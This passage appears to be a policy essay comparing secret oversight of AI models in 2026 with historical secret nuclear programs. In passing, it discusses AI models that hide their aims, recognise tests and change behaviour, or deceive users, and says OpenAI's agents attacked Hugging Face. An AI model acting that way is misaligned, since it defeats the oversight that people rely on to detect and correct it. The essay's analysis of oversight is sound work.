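### The framework nobody outside has read

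The June order also called for a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, to govern how developers give the government early access to models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it did not release the text or name the models likely to fall under it. Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to make the details public.

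OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen more than other companies. They had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting summarised by Campus Technology. They wanted to keep comparing versions of their models during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Smaller developers were unhappy, according to Nolan. They had reason to be, since a company cannot easily prepare for a test if it doesn't know whether the test applies to it.

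The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download. A dangerous open model would be harder to contain because nobody can recall it after its release. Officials may have thought early access matters less for a model everyone will soon be able to examine.

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked for a public framework. They wanted to know which agencies would decide whether a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, but would accept a classified annex for whatever had to stay secret.

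Semafor's commentator doubted that the framework concealed much, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He may be right, but that uncertainty is also a reason to let more people examine the method. It is new, so people have not had years to point out its mistakes, as they have with established tests.

### The accord of September 2026

By autumn the White House was putting more emphasis on an accord with AI companies. Trump and executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary agreement on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and the testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

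The accord fits on one page. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
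4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and is responsible for seeing that the company corrects the faults.

Unlike the June order, this explicitly covers alignment. But the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method, and the findings go to the company's own board. A worried employee at another developer has no right to see them. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

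At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have the board committees meet by the same date. It was too early in December to tell whether the audits would find anything.

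Meanwhile, national security officials had gained influence over AI policy as a whole. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that such appointments framed model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Clayton could still publish a frank report, so Toh's criticism may prove premature.

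### Whether to build advanced AI in secret

The public can still use most of the AI models that governments test in secret, but it could not use the most advanced AI if that were developed in a secret project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Kokotajlo feared that too few people would be able to judge whether the system was aligned, and that the few who controlled it would gain too much power. His argument applies to a company that hides its best model as well as to a state.

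The number of reviewers might matter, by the same arithmetic as for the 23 weapons in fires. If each reviewer independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing an alignment failure, the chance that all of them miss it is 60 percent with ten reviewers and 0.6 percent with a hundred.

A few insiders with access to a model's training records can be more likely to catch a failure than many outsiders without it. Suppose ten insiders can read the records and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing the failure. All ten would miss it about 3 percent of the time. If a hundred outsiders could only question the finished model, and each had a 1 percent chance of noticing, all of them would miss it 37 percent of the time. These percentages are invented, and real reviewers are not independent, especially when they share an employer and the same software. But the example shows that Kokotajlo's case is strongest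 when outsiders could examine the model closely without secrecy, and weak if the alternative is a public chatbot whose developer hides everything else.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI companies were so badly protected that China could steal their most important secrets, and he expected the American government to take over the work in a secure project of its own. He argued that the United States could slow down and deal with alignment if it kept a comfortable lead, but not if a rival had just stolen its best model.

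This argument is serious because a thief does not have to keep the original developer's precautions. It justifies guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and its training methods, but not hiding every test result. Clearances also do not reliably prevent theft. Klaus Fuchs had clearance at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, while he was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

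Secrecy might also slow a race, since rivals are less likely to chase an advance they haven't heard of. But it might also lead them to overestimate how far ahead the other side is. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, when the opposite was true, and they demanded a faster build-up. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger with AI, but it probably depends on whether rivals can see signs of a large project, such as new data centers.

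### Control short of nationalization

A government can control what an AI company does without owning it. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the United States was more likely to combine many smaller means of control than to take over AI companies outright.

Events in 2026 have mostly supported them. The administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. The government also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials could make the voluntary framework hard to refuse by tying it to federal contracts or research money, according to Campus Technology.

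Under this kind of control, a company can keep selling models to the public while doing some of its work in classified programs. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the systems they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Somebody has to check this, and for a model in classified use, part of the check may have to be secret. Such a check would be much closer to a classified search for alignment failures than the June benchmark is.

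A secret development project could exist without outsiders knowing, so the public record can establish only what officials have acknowledged and what other people have proposed:

| Activity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classified tests of models' cyber capabilities | Known. Trump ordered them in June, but in August the White House had not said when testing would begin. |
| Early government access to new models | Known. The White House says the voluntary framework is complete but has not planned to publish it. |
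| Use of advanced models by national security staff | Known. The memorandum of 5 June calls for it. |
| A state project to build the most advanced AI in secret | Proposed. Aschenbrenner expected one and Kokotajlo warned against such secrecy. |
| A classified program to find alignment failures | Hypothetical. |

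## What the cases show and how far they apply to AI

Nobody outside government knows of a classified program that looks for alignment failures, so the best evidence on how one might work comes from older secret programs. All of the six cases below except Three Mile Island involved state secrecy.

| Case | Defect | Who knew first | Where it stalled | Part secrecy played | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
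| RBMK reactor | Steam sped up the reaction, and the shutdown rods could raise the power. | Test engineers, from 1973 (steam) and by 1983 (rods) | Communication and correction | It probably helped keep operators ignorant, but does not explain the missing repairs. | Western modelling, then a Soviet commission |
| Mayak waste tank | The tank had no working cooling. | Plant staff, in 1956 | Detection, because staff misjudged the danger | Small before the explosion, large afterwards | Rumours, emigrants and ecology papers |
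| Rocky Flats | Plutonium stood among flammable materials, and waste drums leaked. | The plant and its owner | Correction, and telling the neighbours | It removed outside pressure. | A second fire, soil samples and later declassification |
| Windscale | The graphite stored energy that operators could not monitor well. | American scientists | Detection at the design stage, then correction | An American ban probably kept the designers ignorant. | The fire and an inquiry |
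| American warheads | Some weapons might detonate in a crash or fire. | Weapons engineers | Correction | It kept accident reports from designers and spared officials public criticism. | Insiders' briefings, Congress and the press |
| Three Mile Island | A valve could stick open while the water level misled operators. | The crew at Davis-Besse, in 1977 | Communication | None | The accident and a public inquiry |

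### Where the warnings stopped

In most of the cases, engineers found the defect. Those working on the RBMK, Rocky Flats, the warheads and the Davis-Besse reactor found it and wrote it down well before the accident or the repair. Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Davis-Besse reactor, did not get the warning to other operators. At Rocky Flats and in the warhead program, the warning reached the people who could act, but they put off the repairs. The RBMK's designers did not get the warning to operators and also put off the repairs.

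Windscale fits this pattern poorly, because the designers did not know about the stored energy and the operators could not see which parts of the pile were hottest. Mayak fits it only partly, because the staff had noticed the defect but did not understand it.

Other insiders, including the designers of the RBMK and of some American warheads, also underestimated the defects they had found. Better analysis might have persuaded them to act sooner, but it would probably not have been enough at Rocky Flats, where the 1957 fire had already shown the danger. Albright and O'Neill blame the plant's failure to learn from that fire on both secrecy and too much emphasis on production. The two causes are hard to separate, because managers can more easily put production first when no outsider can question them.

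Some warnings did lead to prompt fixes. Windscale got its chimney filters, and the Navy changed its Polaris missiles. In both cases a senior person took up the concern, as Oppenheimer had when he sent Feynman to Oak Ridge. A junior engineer in a secret program who cannot find such a sponsor has few other ways to get a concern addressed. Openness does not entirely solve this problem. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC inspector James Creswell also struggled to get his superiors to act on his concerns.

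Secrecy made the clearest difference after the accidents. The ignored warnings at Three Mile Island became public within seven months, but the Soviet Union took almost 32 years to admit the Mayak explosion, and Britain took 30 to release Penney's full report. These delays mattered most to people running similar plants, who might have learned from the details.

### The cases that are missing

The six cases are all examples of ignored warnings, so in each one somebody had detected the defect. They therefore cannot establish how often secret programs fail to detect a defect at all. They are better evidence of what happens to a warning after somebody raises it.

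The cases also cannot show how much secrecy increases the risk that serious defects are neglected. That would require counting how many secret programs neglected such defects and how many repaired them, and doing the same for open programs. There are five examples here of neglect under secrecy and one without it. Five failures among six secret programs would be damning, but five among several hundred might be a better record than open industry's.

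As with the warheads, the missing cases could make secrecy look better or worse. Historians also know more about countries that later opened their archives and about accidents that scattered radioactive material where outsiders could find it.

### The US Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is probably the best example of a secretive nuclear program that worked. It is run jointly by the US Navy and the Department of Energy, and it designs, builds and maintains the reactors of American warships. According to the program's own report (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025), in December 2024 it was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 years of reactor operation, and its ships had "safely" travelled 177 million miles on nuclear power.

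If no serious reactor accident happened in those 7,600 reactor-years, the true rate is very unlikely to be above one in 2,500 reactor-years, because at a higher rate the chance of seeing none would be less than 5 percent. The rate that the *Reactor Safety Study* implied for American civil reactors in the 1970s, about one accident like Three Mile Island in 400 reactor-years, would have produced about 19 such accidents. Naval reactors are smaller and work differently, so the comparison is rough, but luck would not explain so large a gap.

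On paper, the program has the same conflict of interest as the old Atomic Energy Commission, because it both runs its facilities and sets their safety rules. The law also exempts it from review by the NRC and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. In 1989, after allegations of unsafe conditions at the program's Knolls laboratory in New York State, a House subcommittee chairman asked Congress's audit office to investigate.

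The resulting review, GAO (1991), covered the program's two laboratories and the land-based reactors where sailors train. The auditors wrote to more than 4,000 people who worked at Knolls, inviting them to contact the auditors outside working hours to report problems. They took their own radiation readings and air samples, and examined more than 1,700 reports of incidents at the training reactors. They found old contamination, some of it from leaking drums of radioactive sludge, but no accident that had damaged reactor fuel and no basis for the allegations.

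The program seems to have avoided large problems partly by finding and fixing small ones. In one month of 1989, inspectors at its Idaho site recorded 199 faults in radiation safety. Nearly all were minor, and the site's records listed every one as corrected. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), which compared the program's methods with NASA's own, found that the program encouraged staff to disagree. If nobody did, managers had to make sure someone examined the question critically. At Babcock & Wilcox, by contrast, a disagreement among managers left a warning unresolved for months.

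Naval Reactors also sought outside criticism that the law did not require. It asked the NRC to review its designs, and modified one training reactor after the NRC raised concerns about how much radiation an accident might release. Between January 1988 and August 1990, staff at its Bettis laboratory checked 360 NRC documents about faults in civil reactor parts and found 30 that applied to their own reactors. The program has given industry and the public more than 5,000 technical reports. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a review of the program's classification rules, adds that the program publishes extensive safety, health and environmental information.

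GAO found little sign that officials used classification to hide problems. Its auditors read thousands of classified documents and questioned the classification of 11. The program agreed that six of them did not need to be classified. The 11 included reports of a crane that had moved ten feet in high winds and of an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. The auditors did not choose the documents at random, but these examples suggest excessive caution more than a cover-up.

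Outsiders can check only part of the program's record. The auditors had full access, but readers must trust their judgement of classified safety systems. The auditors did not examine the ships, and the training reactors they did examine were together less powerful than one typical commercial reactor. The program's claimed years of reactor operation are believable, though they do not confirm the number of accidents. The total rose from 5,400 in NASA's report to more than 7,600 by the end of 2024, which means about 100 reactors running at a time.

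A serious accident at sea would be hard to hide because the Navy could not conceal the loss of a crew. It acknowledged losing two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968. It could more easily hide fuel damage that hurt nobody, but keeping several such accidents secret would take a lot of luck. If five had happened and each had an independent 50 percent chance of leaking out over the decades, the chance that all five stayed secret would be about 3 percent.

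The program also has incentives that Mayak lacked. Its ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, which accept them on the understanding that they are safe. The Navy could lose that access after an accident, and its crews live beside the reactors. The Navy's record shows that a secretive program need not neglect its defects, but another program might not have the same reasons to be careful.

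### Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

Scholars had already argued about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely for long. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict and are "tightly coupled", meaning one failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to do better than this theory predicted, including air traffic control and the flight crews of two aircraft carriers. They attributed their good records to expertise, a high priority on safety and constant attention to problems. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate, also lists learning from near misses and imagining failures that have not yet happened.

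The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against American nuclear weapons, using declassified archives to uncover close calls unknown to the public. In *The limits of safety* (1993), he argued that backup devices, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe. *Limits of safety*, a conference paper on the same research, gives three reasons. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness, tight coupling lets failures spread, and people inside an organisation have their own interests, which limit what it learns from accidents.

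Sagan's point about interests is the most relevant to secrecy. An officer who reports a near miss may damage his unit's reputation and his own career. This gives him a reason to stay quiet in any organisation, but in a secret one, few outsiders can notice a pattern that insiders would prefer to ignore. Sagan found that political manoeuvring and even cover-ups had limited what people learned from dangerous incidents. The armed services' reluctance to share accident reports with weapons designers supports this finding, as does some Sandia managers' fear that retrofits would look like an admission of mistakes.

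La Porte replied in 1994 that his theory did not compete with Perrow's. According to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), he saw it as a continuation of Perrow's work. His group had deliberately chosen organisations with excellent records and had never claimed that every dangerous organisation could match them. It did not count NASA among those with excellent records.

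This answers the charge of naive optimism but makes the theory hard to test. Researchers who study only successes cannot tell whether failed organisations had the same habits. Perrow added that the Berkeley group had become too close to the people it studied. He and Sagan had the opposite weakness, because they relied mostly on documents written after something had gone wrong, which rarely describe the days when people did their jobs well.

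Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that either side can cite Sagan's near misses as support. A bomb that falls without exploding can be evidence of luck or of good safety devices. They also argue that both sides treated whole industries as equally complex, even though much depends on the design. Air traffic control is safe partly because planes stay far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

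Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups have limits. When the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, a backup seal failed along with the main one, and having a backup had made managers overconfident. But they think engineers can often remove a hazard instead of adding another barrier against it. Using insensitive explosive in a warhead is a similar approach.

One way to judge an organisation is by what it did between near misses. The second large fire at Rocky Flats, fed by many of the same materials as the first, supports Sagan. Naval Reactors supports La Porte, because at least at the sites auditors have seen, it corrected small faults before they became large ones.

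The Berkeley group's theory also gives a reason to worry about secrecy. Bourrier explains that the group originally defined a high-reliability organisation partly by its relations with society, which had to insist that the organisation never fail. People cannot insist on this if they do not know about the program. The Navy has to satisfy foreign ports and congressional auditors about its reactors, but a program hidden from everyone except its sponsors might face no such demand.

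### A worked example with invented numbers

An organisation that detects a problem has only begun to learn from it. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European association of safety specialists, lists reporting, analysis and planning corrective action among the necessary steps. A simple model combines them into three:

chance of correction = chance of detection × chance of communication × chance of action

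Here the chance of communication applies only to detected defects, and the chance of action only to those communicated. All the numbers below are invented.

| Scenario | Detection | Communication | Action | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Better detection | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Better communication and action | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |

Even perfect detection would raise the result only to 0.25. The organisation already finds most of its defects, so it gains more by making sure somebody hears about them and acts.

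The advice changes if detection is poor. If the chance of detection is 0.2 and the chances of communication and action are 0.5 each, the organisation corrects only 5 percent of its defects. Raising communication and action to 0.8 each would increase this to 13 percent, while raising detection alone to 0.6 would increase it to 15 percent. The nuclear cases look more like the table. AI may be closer to this example, because a model's hidden aim is harder to find than a tank without cooling.

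The model leaves out how the steps affect one another. A convincing demonstration makes people more likely to pass on a warning and act on it, so better detection can help more than the table shows. The model also leaves out time. If each year's decision were independent, a 20 percent chance of correction each year would become 67 percent over five years, but the same officials often reject the same warning for the same reasons.

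It also treats every defect as equally serious and every repair as successful. The shielding at Rocky Flats protected workers from radiation but became fuel in the next fire. Maximising communication could also do harm, because false alarms can take up time needed for real ones, and a widely shared warning may help an attacker exploit a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

### How AI differs from a reactor

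A developer can copy an AI model exactly and let several outside teams test it at once, each with its own methods. This was never possible with a reactor like Chernobyl's. Secrecy is therefore more harmful with AI, because it rules out this kind of review. A classified program could recover some of the benefit by giving a copy to a second cleared team, much as Los Alamos and Livermore study each other's weapons. But thieves can also copy a model, which strengthens the case for guarding the model itself.

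Radioactive contamination let outsiders such as Martell and the Oak Ridge ecologists investigate plants they could not enter. A model that hides its aims while running on a government's own computers may leave nothing for outsiders to find. Secrecy would then be more harmful, because only insiders could raise the alarm. In this respect AI is closer to warheads than to plants, since a badly designed warhead leaves no trace until it has an accident. But a model that interferes with other people's systems does leave evidence, as Hugging Face discovered when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

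Unlike a reactor, an AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. This makes keeping test questions secret less harmful, and sometimes useful. Outsiders can also learn less from questioning a model, so excluding them does less harm. But secrecy about real use becomes more harmful. If tests are unreliable, records of what a model did in ordinary work matter more, and if only a few cleared people use the model, fewer people can notice odd behaviour.

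Scientists understood the basic physics of reactors well enough to find a fault from a distance, as Western analysts did with the RBMK's rods. No comparable theory predicts how a trained AI model will behave in a new situation. Secrecy is therefore more harmful in AI, because nobody knows in advance which specialists will have the right idea, and a small cleared staff may not include them. The lack of theory also makes repairs harder. Soviet engineers knew how to redesign the rods once they accepted that there was a fault, but a developer who catches a model deceiving its users may not know how to stop the deception.

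A classified AI program could reduce this disadvantage by using published research, as the Navy's engineers used the NRC's reports on civil reactors. About one in twelve of those reports applied to the reactors at Bettis. A much larger share of published AI research could apply to secret models if they closely resembled public ones, but that share would fall as their designs diverged.
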